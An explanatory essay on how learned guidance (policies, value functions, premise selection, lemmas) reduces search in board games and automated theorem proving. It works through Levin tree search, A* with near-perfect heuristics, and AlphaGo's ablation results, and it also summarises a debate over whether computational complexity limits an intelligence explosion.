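# How far learned intuition can shrink search in games and theorem proving

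## Search trees and the claim that intelligence consists in pruning them

A search tree represents everything that can follow from a starting point. In a board game, the starting point is the current position, each legal move branches to a new position, and each reply branches again. Programs that play chess or Go search such trees for a move, and theorem provers search them for a proof. Both are limited by the tree's exponential growth. If each point has b branches on average (the branching factor) and the program looks d steps ahead (the depth), a full search visits about b^d points.

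A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, means considering about 35^12 positions, or 3.4 × 10^18. Go's search tree is far larger. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the roboticist Eric Jang, who spent a sabbatical rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo, says that an empty board offers 361 moves and that a game played to the end lasts around 300. If every move offered 361 choices, there would be 361^300 possible games, a number with 768 digits. Jang notes that this overcounts, because the board fills up and different orders of play lead to the same position. Allowing for the filling board still leaves roughly 10^684.

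A proof is a path through a tree of the same kind. The tree starts from the statement to prove, each permitted inference step leads to a state with new goals, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. If a step splits a goal into several, each needs its own path. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Simon give the minimal example of solving AX + B = CX + D. Subtracting CX from both sides, then B, then dividing by A − C solves the equation without any real choice along the way, so this tree has a branching factor of one. Most theorems do require choices, and Newell and Simon report that early theorem provers were "continually incapacitated by the combinatorial explosion of their search trees".

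No serious program searches the full tree. The usual measure of how much a program skips is its effective branching factor, which is the branching factor of a uniform tree with the same depth as the search and as many points as the search visited. Suppose a chess program visits a million positions and reaches depth 12. The twelfth root of a million is about 3.2, so the program searched as if each position offered about three moves instead of 35. A program that tried every move would visit a million positions before finishing the fourth level.

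### How guidance cuts the tree

A policy is a learned function that gives each available move or proof step a probability of being worth trying. It narrows the tree. If a policy always had the right chess move among its top three, a search twelve moves deep would shrink from 3.4 × 10^18 positions to 3^12, about half a million.

A value function makes the tree shorter. It estimates directly from a position how likely a player is to win, or how likely a goal is to have a proof, so the search can stop there. Jang compares this to human Go players stopping dozens of moves before the end because both can see who has won.

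Theorem provers have a further difficulty, since every fact in the library is a candidate for the next step. With 100,000 known facts, there are 10^25 ways to pick a sequence of five. If a filter that takes little compute first picks the hundred facts most likely to matter, 10^10 remain. This filtering is called premise selection. Like the other kinds of guidance, it risks discarding what the proof needs.

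Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, uses both a policy and a value function and grows the tree unevenly, one position at a time. For every move in the tree, the program records the number of visits n, the average result Q of those visits, and the probability P that the policy assigns to the move.

1. The program walks down from the current position, and at each point takes the move with the highest score Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n), where N is the total number of visits so far to all the moves at that point and c is a constant.
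2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and runs the networks on it. The policy supplies probabilities for the moves from there, and the value function supplies an estimate of who will win. (Older programs played random moves to the end of the game at this stage and noted the winner.)
3. It carries the estimate back up the path, adds one to each visit count and folds the estimate into each average.

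After perhaps a thousand rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. In Jang's account, it then discards the tree and builds a new one on its next turn.

For example, suppose c = 1 and a position has N = 100. A favourite with P = 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.5 scores about 0.56. A less likely move with P = 0.1, four visits and an average of 0.45 scores 0.65, so it gets the next visit because it has had so few. But an untried move with P = 0.001 scores only 0.01, counting its unknown average as zero. If the favourite stays at 0.56, the untried move won't match that score until the position has had some 300,000 visits. Although the formula doesn't exclude the move, a search limited to a thousand rounds would never try it, even if it were the winning one.

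### The case for a limit

Some people take exponential growth to mean that thinking harder, or being smarter, cannot achieve very much. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, turns this against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the result is far beyond human intelligence within a very short time. (He first made the case on another novelist's blog, and Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.)

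Naam's premise is that the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the exact equations are still impractical to solve for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take time proportional to the square of the system's size. If designing intelligence scales the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is the square root of that factor, or about 19%. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so all the later generations together can at most double the first AI's intelligence.

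Faster computers help even less with an exponential problem. A chess program that tries all 35 moves in every position searches just under two moves further ahead on a computer a thousand times faster.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software designer, argues for a limit on different grounds in his March 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*. He starts from what he calls computational irreducibility. Many systems, he holds, already do computations as sophisticated as any that a person or an AI could use to predict them, so there is no general way to find the outcome without working through the steps. He argues that science is possible because every such system also contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that allow a shortcut. Wolfram expects AI to help find some of these pockets, but not to remove the irreducibility that remains.

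Wolfram also tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. He trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, and had it continue a pattern from its first half. The network got simple behaviour basically right, but its predictions of complicated behaviour were often roughly right and wrong in the details, and small errors spoiled everything after them. The test covered only one small network and one rule, and Wolfram concedes that the error sometimes fell suddenly during training and that he cannot rule out further drops.

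A cellular automaton involves no choices, so its tree is a single line with nothing to prune. If Wolfram is right about irreducibility, it limits value functions, which estimate an outcome without computing every step that leads to it, but it leaves open how much a policy can prune.

### The case for pruning

Newell and Simon had described intelligence in nearly the opposite terms some forty years earlier. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that a symbol system (their term for any brain or machine that stores and rearranges symbols) solves problems by search, generating candidate structures and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution. They add that the amount of search does not measure the intelligence involved, and that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search".

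Their main example was chess. The search trees of chess programs at the time sometimes had a million branches or more, while grandmasters, on the evidence they cite, seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters looked nearly as deeply as the programs but considered very few moves at each point. They could do this because they had learned to recognise something like 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to moves worth considering.

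The lecture also makes two concessions that advocates of pruning tend to leave out. First, selectivity usually reduces branching without eliminating it, so the explosion is "only postponed". Second, guidance depends on structure in the search space. If solutions are scattered at random, one searcher can be luckier than another but not more intelligent. Newell and Simon were also too pessimistic about brute force, which they thought unlikely to produce good chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a very large search and modest judgement. Search and guidance can partly substitute for each other, so a strong player may have much of one and little of the other.

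The pseudonymous essayist Gwern answers Naam most directly in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which lays out the limit argument step by step. Most tasks that matter are computationally hard, and hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earns slightly more as a result, and changes little in the long run. Gwern thinks each of these premises is questionable or false, and the conclusion needs all of them. He also notes that Nathan Myhrvold, the former Microsoft technologist, had made a similar argument that listed chess and Go among the things computers could already do, although both games are hard in the same sense that was supposed to protect mathematicians from computers.

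Gwern's criticism of Naam's arithmetic is partly out of date. He ridicules a version in which the AI designs a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself", when it could simply have copied itself. Naam's updated post gives 40% and 19% instead, so this objection no longer applies. Gwern's other objection, that the model holds resources fixed, still applies. Naam's figures come out exactly if every generation works for the same length of time, on the same hardware, and starts its design from scratch. If each generation instead builds on earlier work, the same square law gives linear growth, with no ceiling and no explosion. The ceiling therefore depends on a doubtful assumption, but there is reason to doubt a takeoff even without that assumption. The question is still open. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds growth towards a vertical asymptote harder to reach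 than recent economic models imply, but it leaves room for growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes vertical.

Jang mainly offers an example, AlphaGo. Computer scientists had long thought Go intractable for search, but AlphaGo beat a leading professional, Lee Sedol, in 2016. Jang is puzzled by how a network of about ten layers can "amortize the simulation of something so deep" in the game tree. Amortising search means doing computation once, in training, to reduce the search needed each time the network is used. A value network predicts the likely winner from a Go position, skipping ahead perhaps a hundred moves in a fully deterministic system.

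That probably does not refute Wolfram, because the network gives one approximate number, while his experiment required the value of every cell. He could also say that Go turned out to contain a large pocket of reducibility. But he could say the same after any success, and nobody seems to have a way of telling how large the pocket in a given problem is without training a network on it.

Defenders of a limit still have replies. Naam remarks that a fast approximation may be wrong, which is a problem for an AI that is redesigning itself. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of Gwern's essay, *Complexity no bar to AI*, grants the exceptions but still calls complexity "a decent heuristic", especially for judging how hard it is to approximate an answer in the average case. In another exchange, a critic raised chaotic systems, which an AI might never predict well. Gwern answered that an AI could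 control what it cannot predict, and that humans could hardly use such systems to protect themselves if AIs could not master them. He rejected the easier reply that humans cannot do the hard tasks either, because it leaves open the argument he finds in Naam that AIs cannot solve harder problems than humans can, and so everyone is equally powerful.

### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from running together questions that have different answers.

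A chess player can choose a good move without proving that it wins. A proof would have to include a winning answer to every possible reply. Guidance can reduce the winner's own moves to one per position, but all the opponent's moves have to stay. For a forced win twelve moves long, six by each side, with 35 choices at each turn, even perfect guidance leaves about 35^6 lines of play, or nearly two billion. Proofs in mathematics are often more manageable, because a proof may be short and quick to check even if it took a long search to find.

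Sometimes describing a problem differently removes the need for a search tree. Newell and Simon use a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One could answer this by trying every arrangement, but it is enough to notice that the missing corners have the same colour. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the covering is impossible. Newell and Simon add that redescribing the problem may only move the search into the space of possible descriptions.

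Theorems about hardness mostly concern the worst case as problems grow without bound, so they don't show that the instances people care about are out of reach. The travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every instance would yield fast methods for a vast family of other problems, and nobody has one. Yet Gwern cites exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Similarly, the hardness results for Go apply to boards of ever larger size, but people play on one size. Some claims of hardness also rest on conjectures that could be false, such as the 1999 conjecture that the logical problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables (the exponential time hypothesis). Worst-case theorems do apply where someone picks the instances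 to be difficult, as in cryptography, or where the answers have no pattern to learn.

A computer a thousand times faster can search a thousand times as many positions in the same time, which adds just under two moves of depth when the branching factor is 35 and about six when it is 3.2. Guidance that lowers the effective branching factor from 35 to 3.2 helps more because it slows the growth of the search with depth. It roughly triples the depth reachable with any given amount of computation, so the gain in moves increases as more computation becomes available. The search still grows exponentially, as Newell and Simon said it would.

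Searching even a fixed number of moves deeper than an opponent may give a large advantage. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating, 2882, with the program Komodo's 2016 rating, 3358. The gap implies that Komodo would have an expected score of 94% per game and, ignoring draws, about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. But nature is not an opponent, so a chemist who can model one more electron than a rival may have gained very little.

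## How much search a given quality of guidance saves

Suppose a program chooses each step of a proof at random, using the probabilities its policy supplies, and checks the proof only at the end. If the policy gives the right first step probability p₁, the right second step probability p₂ and so on, one attempt at an L-step proof succeeds with probability π = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L. The program then needs 1/π independent attempts on average to succeed. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − π)^N, which is about 63% when N = 1/π and reaches 95% when N is about 3/π. If the theorem has several proofs, π is the sum of their probabilities.

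A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The steps are tactics, commands that turn a goal into simpler goals or close it. If a theorem has a single proof of 40 steps, and 50 tactics are available at each step, blind search has 50^40 sequences to try, or about 10^68. A policy that gives the right tactic probability 0.5 at every step needs 2^40 attempts on average, or about 10^12. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the average to about 68 attempts.

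A policy that gives the right tactic probability p = 0.9 at each step needs about 68 attempts to find a 40-step proof, but about 2 × 10^18 to find a 400-step one. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but each step now multiplies it by 1/p instead of the branching factor. That multiplier is 50 for blind search, 2 at p = 0.5 and 1.11 at p = 0.9. To find the 400-step proof in 68 attempts, the policy would have to give the right tactic a probability of about 0.99. To keep the number of attempts the same for a proof ten times as long, a policy has to err roughly a tenth as often.

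A policy's average accuracy can be misleading because the probabilities multiply. If all 40 steps have probability 0.9, lowering one of them to 0.0001 reduces the average only to 0.88 but raises the expected number of attempts from 68 to about 610,000.

### Searching without repeating attempts

Independent attempts waste work by repeating one another. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) describes Levin tree search, which avoids this by recording every path it has tried. For each point at the edge of the explored tree, the program computes d/π, where π is the probability of the path to that point and d is the number of points on the path, counting the start. It then expands the point with the lowest ratio, adding all the possible next steps from there.

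Dividing by π favours likely paths, and d is included because ordering by probability alone can fail. Suppose the policy gives a useless tactic probability 0.5 at the first step and, once that tactic is chosen, probability 1 at every later step. The path that repeats the tactic stays at probability 0.5, so a search ordered by probability alone would follow it forever and never reach a proof with probability 0.25.

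Orseau and colleagues prove that their search reaches a solution within c = d/π expansions, where d is the length of the path to the solution and π is the probability the policy assigns to that path. Every node expanded before the solution has a ratio of length to probability of at most c, so a path with probability q contains at most q × c nodes. The paths to the tips of the explored tree lie on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their lengths to at most c. Every expanded node lies on at least one of these paths, so the search expands at most c nodes.

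For the 40-step proof at p = 0.5, the bound is about 4.5 × 10^13 expansions. That is no better than 10^12 independent attempts of 40 steps each, except that it is a guarantee and the other figure is an average. The bound also can't be improved much in general. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* restates a result by Orseau and Lelis: for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs a number of expansions proportional to d/π in the worst case. (*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) itself uses the bound as the quantity to minimise in training, and *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search to pieces of reasoning that a language model proposes.)

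Particular problems can be much easier than the worst case. If different paths lead to the same state, the program can drop the repeats, which sometimes leaves very few states to search. Having many solutions also helps, but it helps sampling more than Levin tree search. In a tree with two equally likely choices at each point, where half of the paths of length 40 end in a solution, sampling paths of that length succeeds after about two attempts. Levin tree search tries the shorter paths first, so it expands about a trillion points before it reaches a solution.

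Leonid Levin published his search method in 1973, and Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, used it to define a problem's conceptual jump size as a ratio of effort to probability. If a solution takes time t to generate and test, and the machine's present knowledge gives it probability p, the jump size is t/p. Levin's method finds the solution in about that time, and Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* describes the jump size as the measure that goes with that search. Because it depends on what the machine already knows, the same problem can be a small jump for one machine and far too large for another. Training makes jumps smaller, but a machine that learns from its own successes can only learn from problems whose jumps are already small enough for it to solve.

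The experiments by Orseau and colleagues illustrate both points. They used 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each level had four boxes. The player has four possible moves at each step, and the solutions found were about 40 moves long, so the raw search space is about 4^40, or 10^24, move sequences. With a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, Levin tree search solved 88 levels. With a trained network as the policy and no such limit, it solved all 1,000 in a total of 6.6 million expansions. The easiest 95% of the levels took fewer than 170 expansions each on average, but the two hardest together took nearly four million, more than half the total. The network had learned only from levels it could solve in a single sampled attempt, about 65% of them, so the hardest levels needed more search to make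 up for missing guidance.

Training the network took 3.5 billion steps, about 500 times as many as the whole test. LAMA, a general-purpose planner that gets its guidance from the puzzle's rules, solved the same levels in 3.15 million expansions with no training. The learned policy clearly beat blind search, but it's much less clear that it beat a good conventional heuristic, at least on this many levels.

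Adding 1% random noise to the policy reduced the total from 6.6 million to 5 million expansions. Noise helps because it limits how much a single very low probability can lengthen the search. With four moves available, each now gets a probability of at least 0.0025, so a correct move that the network had rated at one in a million multiplies the search by at most 400. Over the other 40 steps, the noise lengthens the search by a factor of about 1.5 in total.

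### When a wrong step shows at once

So far, the program could detect a mistake only at the end of an attempt. Suppose instead that it can detect every wrong step immediately. It can then stay where it is and try again, and a step with probability p takes 1/p tries on average. These averages now add up instead of multiplying, so the expected total is 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_L. For the 40-step proof at p = 0.5, this comes to 80 tries instead of 10^12 attempts.

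| Probability of the right tactic | 40 steps, errors show only at the end (attempts) | 40 steps, errors show at once (tries) | 400 steps, errors show only at the end (attempts) | 400 steps, errors show at once (tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (blind) | 10^68 | 2,000 | 10^680 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 10^12 | 80 | 10^120 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 44 | 2 × 10^18 | 444 |

Even blind guessing proves the 400-step theorem in 20,000 tries if there is immediate feedback on each step, whereas a policy that picks the right step 90% of the time has no realistic chance without that feedback. Recognising mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them, which is a reason to want a value function as well as a policy. With a perfect value function, the total number of tries would be the sum of the tries needed at each step instead of their product.

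Proof assistants provide only part of this feedback. Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't apply but accepts any that does, even if it leads nowhere. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) model both cases in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*. They start with a search that retries each step until it succeeds, within a budget of N expansions. Each expansion samples and checks one tactic. The search finds the proof if all the steps together take at most N expansions. For 40 steps, each with a chance p = 0.5 of success per attempt, a budget of 100 is enough about 98% of the time.

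They then assume that each miss uses κ expansions, because a valid but useless tactic can lead the search into a branch that it must explore before returning. This has the same effect as cutting the budget from N to L + (N − L)/κ. If a proof has four steps (L = 4) and each miss uses ten expansions (κ = 10), a budget of 256 is equivalent to only about 29.

Treating κ as constant is a simplification, and the result depends heavily on its size. If every wrong branch offers two plausible continuations at each point for ten steps before it fails, it contains about 2,000 states. The 40-step proof at p = 0.5 involves about 40 misses, so the search would take about 82,000 expansions, far more than 80 but far less than 10^12. The search now grows exponentially with the number of steps it takes to detect a mistake, and only linearly with the length of the proof.

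The model also covers fatal mistakes, from which the search never returns. If a miss is fatal with probability q, then even a search with an unlimited budget gets past a step only with probability p/(p + (1 − p)q). The chance of finishing is again a product of per-step probabilities, so it can be small even when fatal mistakes are rare. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the probability is 0.91 per step but only about 2% over 40 steps. Ousherovitch and Tewari recommend restarting from the beginning after a fixed number of expansions to escape such mistakes, though restarting too early abandons good paths.

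Some training rules fit a policy to the search that will use it. Ordinary training on known proofs minimises the sum of −log p over the steps, where p is the probability the policy gives to each step of the proof. This sum equals log(1/π), where π is the probability that one attempt gets every step right and 1/π is the expected number of independent attempts. Minimising it makes sense if a single error ruins the attempt. If the search can retry a step, raising that step's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 saves about a tenth of a try on average, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 saves 90. Training rules designed for such a search therefore put less weight on tactics that it would probably sample anyway.

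They tested this in Lean with a seven-billion-parameter language model and 458 theorems whose known proofs have two to five steps. At 16 expansions, training with the rule matched to each search method gained 2.0 percentage points over ordinary training for independent attempts and 4.4 points for best-first search, which always extends the path with the highest score. At 256 expansions, the gains were 4.2 and 6.9 points. This fits the idea that matching the training to the search matters more when there is more search, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The confidence intervals overlap, the larger runs covered only about 410 of the theorems, and the runs at 1,024 expansions finished too few theorems to support a conclusion.

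The absolute success rates are perhaps more informative. In a separate comparison with a limit of 256 expansions as well as time limits, the best combination of training and search proved 26.9% of the theorems. If the policy gave each correct step of a five-step proof a probability of 0.1 and errors showed immediately, 50 tries would be enough on average. So most failures probably involve at least one necessary step that the policy gives almost no probability, or wrong branches that use up the budget, although the time limits must account for some.

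### Why an almost perfect estimate may not be enough

Helmert and Röger (2008) show in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* that even a very accurate value function does not remove the need for search in some very simple problems if the program has to find the shortest solution.

Helmert and Röger analyse A\*, a standard method for finding shortest plans. For each state, A\* adds the number of actions taken so far to an estimate of the number still needed, and it expands the states with the lowest totals first. The estimate must never be too high. To prove that a plan of length C is optimal, A\* must expand every state whose total is below C, because each might lead to a shorter plan. They assume an "almost perfect" estimate, which equals the true number of actions still needed minus a small constant c (or zero, if that would be negative). For planning problems in which finding the shortest plan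 is NP-hard, no fast method can compute such an estimate unless P = NP.

In the planning problem Gripper, a robot with two arms carries n balls from one room to another. If n is even, the shortest plans carry two balls per trip, and the pairs can be chosen in any order. Partway through such a plan, the second room can contain any even-sized subset of the balls, and the number of these subsets grows as 2^n. Every resulting state lies on some shortest plan, so the steps already taken plus the steps remaining equal C, the length of a shortest plan. If the estimate of the remaining steps is one too low, each state's estimated total is C − 1, which is less than C, so A\* has to expand all of them.

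With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 actions. If the estimate's error c is 1, A\* expands at least 5,046,269 states, half of all reachable states. If c = 3, it expands practically all of them, so the estimate gives no real advantage over blind search. Helmert and Röger prove similar results for an elevator problem with c = 4 and for a problem of rearranging stacked blocks with c = 1. Ira Pohl had proved in 1977 that a constant error keeps the search linear in the length of the plan if no two paths lead to the same state, but in planning problems different paths constantly lead to the same state.

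The difficulty in Gripper lies in ruling out a shorter plan. If any good plan will do, the robot can carry the balls two at a time in any order, so a policy can hardly go wrong. But having so many equivalent solutions makes it hard to prove that none is shorter. Helmert and Röger note that planners which accept any solution finish the standard set of 20 Gripper problems in a few milliseconds, while the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than eight.

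The theorem applies to A\* and related methods that depend only on such estimates. It covers families of problems that Helmert and Röger selected, and they leave average cases open. A program that treats the balls in Gripper as interchangeable needs to know only how many are in each room, and it can solve the problem optimally in polynomial time. A better description of the problem removes search that a better estimate could not, as it did with the dominoes on the cut chessboard.

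### How lemmas change the exponent

Lemmas can shorten a search by dividing a proof into parts that a program can prove separately. Suppose a 40-step proof, in which the program has a probability p = 0.5 of getting each step right, splits into four lemmas of ten steps each. Each lemma takes 2^10 = 1,024 attempts on average, so the four together take about 4,100 ten-step attempts, compared with about 10^12 forty-step attempts for the undivided proof. Once the program proves a lemma, it never has to go back past it, so the attempts for each lemma add instead of multiplying. The same is true of single steps when errors show immediately.

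The program still has to find the lemmas. If the policy proposes the right four only once in a thousand tries, and the program spends a few thousand attempts on each wrong set before giving up, the total is roughly four million attempts. That is still a large reduction in search. But there are infinitely many possible lemmas, and when a proof needs an unusual one, the policy may be so unlikely to propose it that the reduction disappears.

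The second reason is reuse, which Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) analyse in *Don't Eliminate Cut*. In logic, a cut is a step that proves a lemma and then uses it. In their example, deriving a statement B takes seven steps, and the goal is "(B and B) and (B and B)". Proving B as a lemma means the proof contains those seven steps once instead of four times. If the doubling continues for ten levels, a proof with lemmas needs the seven steps and about ten more, while a proof without them repeats the derivation 2^10 times and takes more than 7,000 steps.

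Sonoda and colleagues consider proofs in which lemmas depend on other lemmas to a depth D. They assume that such a proof has a size of at most about λ^D if it states each lemma once, and at least about Λ^D if it writes out every use in full, where Λ is larger than λ. With λ = 2, Λ = 4 and D = 10, these bounds are about a thousand steps and a million steps. They aim to explain why it helps to propose lemmas before trying to prove them, as several recent Lean provers do.

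The main theorem of Sonoda and colleagues concerns how much training data a prover needs. They first show that the prover's guaranteed success rate falls in proportion to K, the number of decisions in a proof. A number of training examples proportional to (K/δ)^(1/s) is enough to keep the failure rate below δ, where s depends on how quickly the policy's errors shrink with more data and on how clearly the best tactics stand out. By this bound, a prover without lemmas needs at least on the order of (Λ/λ)^(D/s) times as many examples as one with lemmas. In the example above, with s = 1/4, that ratio would be about 10^12.

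This rests on a good many assumptions:

- The policy changes smoothly from one proof state to a similar one.
- At each state the search considers only the policy's k favourite tactics, and it always finds a proof that these tactics allow.
- Near-ties between the last tactic on that list and the first one off it are rare.
- The policy's errors fall as a power of the amount of data.
- The learner can infer from written-out proofs which lemmas lie behind them.

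The gap between λ and Λ is also an assumption, although Sonoda and colleagues show that it follows from a simpler condition. If at least r lemmas or goals at each level use every lemma on the next level down, the written-out proof has at least r^D parts.

Sonoda and colleagues write that a learner without lemmas "provably requires exponentially more data". Their theorem is weaker, because both data requirements are amounts that suffice, not amounts that are necessary. It shows that their guarantee requires exponentially more data without lemmas, but does not rule out another learner that could manage without them on much less. The comparison also gives only the prover with lemmas a memory of the goals it has already proved. A prover without lemmas would avoid much of the repetition if it had such a memory.

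The theorem applies to collections of theorems whose proofs reuse lemmas heavily, and it assumes that a policy for proposing those lemmas can be learned from examples. It doesn't make the hardest problems easier, because the search exponent stays the same for a theorem whose shortest proof is long even with every useful lemma available.

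## Go: what AlphaGo's networks removed and what search they left

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the game therefore depends on which groups will survive.

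Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^124 in chess. (Jang's figure for Go is larger because he assumes games twice as long.)

Go programs lagged far behind chess programs because Go positions are hard to evaluate, not only because the game tree is so large. The full chess tree is also too large to search, so chess programs look some way ahead and then apply a handwritten evaluation. Adding up the value of each side's remaining pieces is already a decent start. In Go every stone is worth the same, and the worth of a group depends on a fight that may be dozens of moves away. Nobody found a usable formula for that. Alpha-beta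 search, the standard chess method, which skips moves that a known reply already refutes, never worked well in Go.

The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. They judged each new position with a rollout rather than a formula. A rollout is a game played quickly to the end with partly random moves. Two of these programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached 6 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the online server KGS. But rollouts often misjudge a position, for instance when a group lives only if its owner finds the one correct reply.

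### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network has 13 layers. Silver and colleagues trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the move the human had played. On a million positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

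AlphaGo did not use that version in its matches. The version averaged its answer over eight rotations and reflections of the board, and needed 55 milliseconds per position. The match version took 4.8 milliseconds and was right 55.4% of the time. When both networks chose moves without search, the more accurate one won 69% of the games. Inside AlphaGo's search it won 5%, presumably because the program could examine far fewer positions in the same time. A search uses its guidance at every position, so the extra computing time can easily outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

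A second policy network started as a copy of the first and then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with training that made the winning side's moves more likely. It beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker, human-trained policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one. Their explanation fits the arithmetic of policy-guided search, in which giving one necessary move a very low probability can lengthen the search more than giving many moves slightly low probabilities.

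The stronger policy supplied the training data for the value network. A first attempt, on positions from human games, failed because all the positions in a game share one result and the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then had the policy networks play 30 million games and took one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network had stopped memorising. The network is an unusually direct example of amortised search, because one evaluation came close to the accuracy of playing the position out many times with the stronger policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

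AlphaGo also kept rollouts, in which a small policy based on local patterns chose the moves. This policy matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took two microseconds per move instead of the policy network's three milliseconds.

The search picks its way down the tree with the rule given earlier, Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n), where P comes from the human-trained policy and c is 5. When it reaches a new position, it combines the two kinds of evaluation as

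V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z,

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and λ is 0.5. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.3. A single rollout is very noisy, but Q averages the values from all the visits that pass through a move. After choosing the most visited move, the program keeps the part of the tree below it for its next turn. (Jang describes it as discarding the whole tree.)

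### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured the parts of AlphaGo separately by running a tournament between versions with some parts removed. Each version ran on a single machine with five seconds per move. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, on which a lead of D points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 76% for a lead of 200 points.

| Source of move probabilities | Evaluation of positions | Elo rating |
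|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2177 |
| Simple pattern-based policy | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Simple pattern-based policy | Value network | 1655 |
| Policy network, no search | None | 1517 |
| Simple pattern-based policy | Rollouts | 1457 |

The full program leads the bare policy network by 1,373 rating points, which means the network would be expected to win about one game in 2,700 against it. The bare network won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, rated 1929. So the paper's summary, that the networks without lookahead play at the level of the best earlier tree-search programs, somewhat overstates their strength.

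Replacing AlphaGo's policy network with simple patterns lowered its Elo rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. In 2016, then, AlphaGo still gained more from rollouts, which play crude games to the end, than from its value network's learned estimate of who was winning. The two complemented each other because the value network approximates the result of strong play, while a rollout gives the exact result of a weakly played game.

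AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games in October 2015, though he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. According to Silver and colleagues, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions during the match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. That comparison shows how selective the search was, but it overstates the computation saved, because evaluating the networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than evaluating a traditional heuristic. The match version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs).

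AlphaGo grew stronger with more search, but the gains shrank. At two seconds per move on one machine, going from one search thread to two added 190 Elo points, while going from 16 to 32 added 89. The largest version, with 280 GPUs, reached an Elo rating of 3168. Training the three networks on 50 GPUs took about three weeks, one day and one week, or around 1,450 GPU-days in total, not counting the compute used to generate the 30 million games for the value network.

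### AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

AlphaGo learned its policy from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own search instead. Its single network outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and its search uses no rollouts.

Training begins with random weights. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations of tree search for each move, and records the share of visits that every move received. It then shifts the network's move probabilities towards those shares and its value estimate towards the actual result of the game. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search spends 60% of its visits on it, training pushes the 10% towards 60%. The next search therefore starts where the last one finished and can use its simulations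 to look further ahead. A new version of the network starts generating the self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

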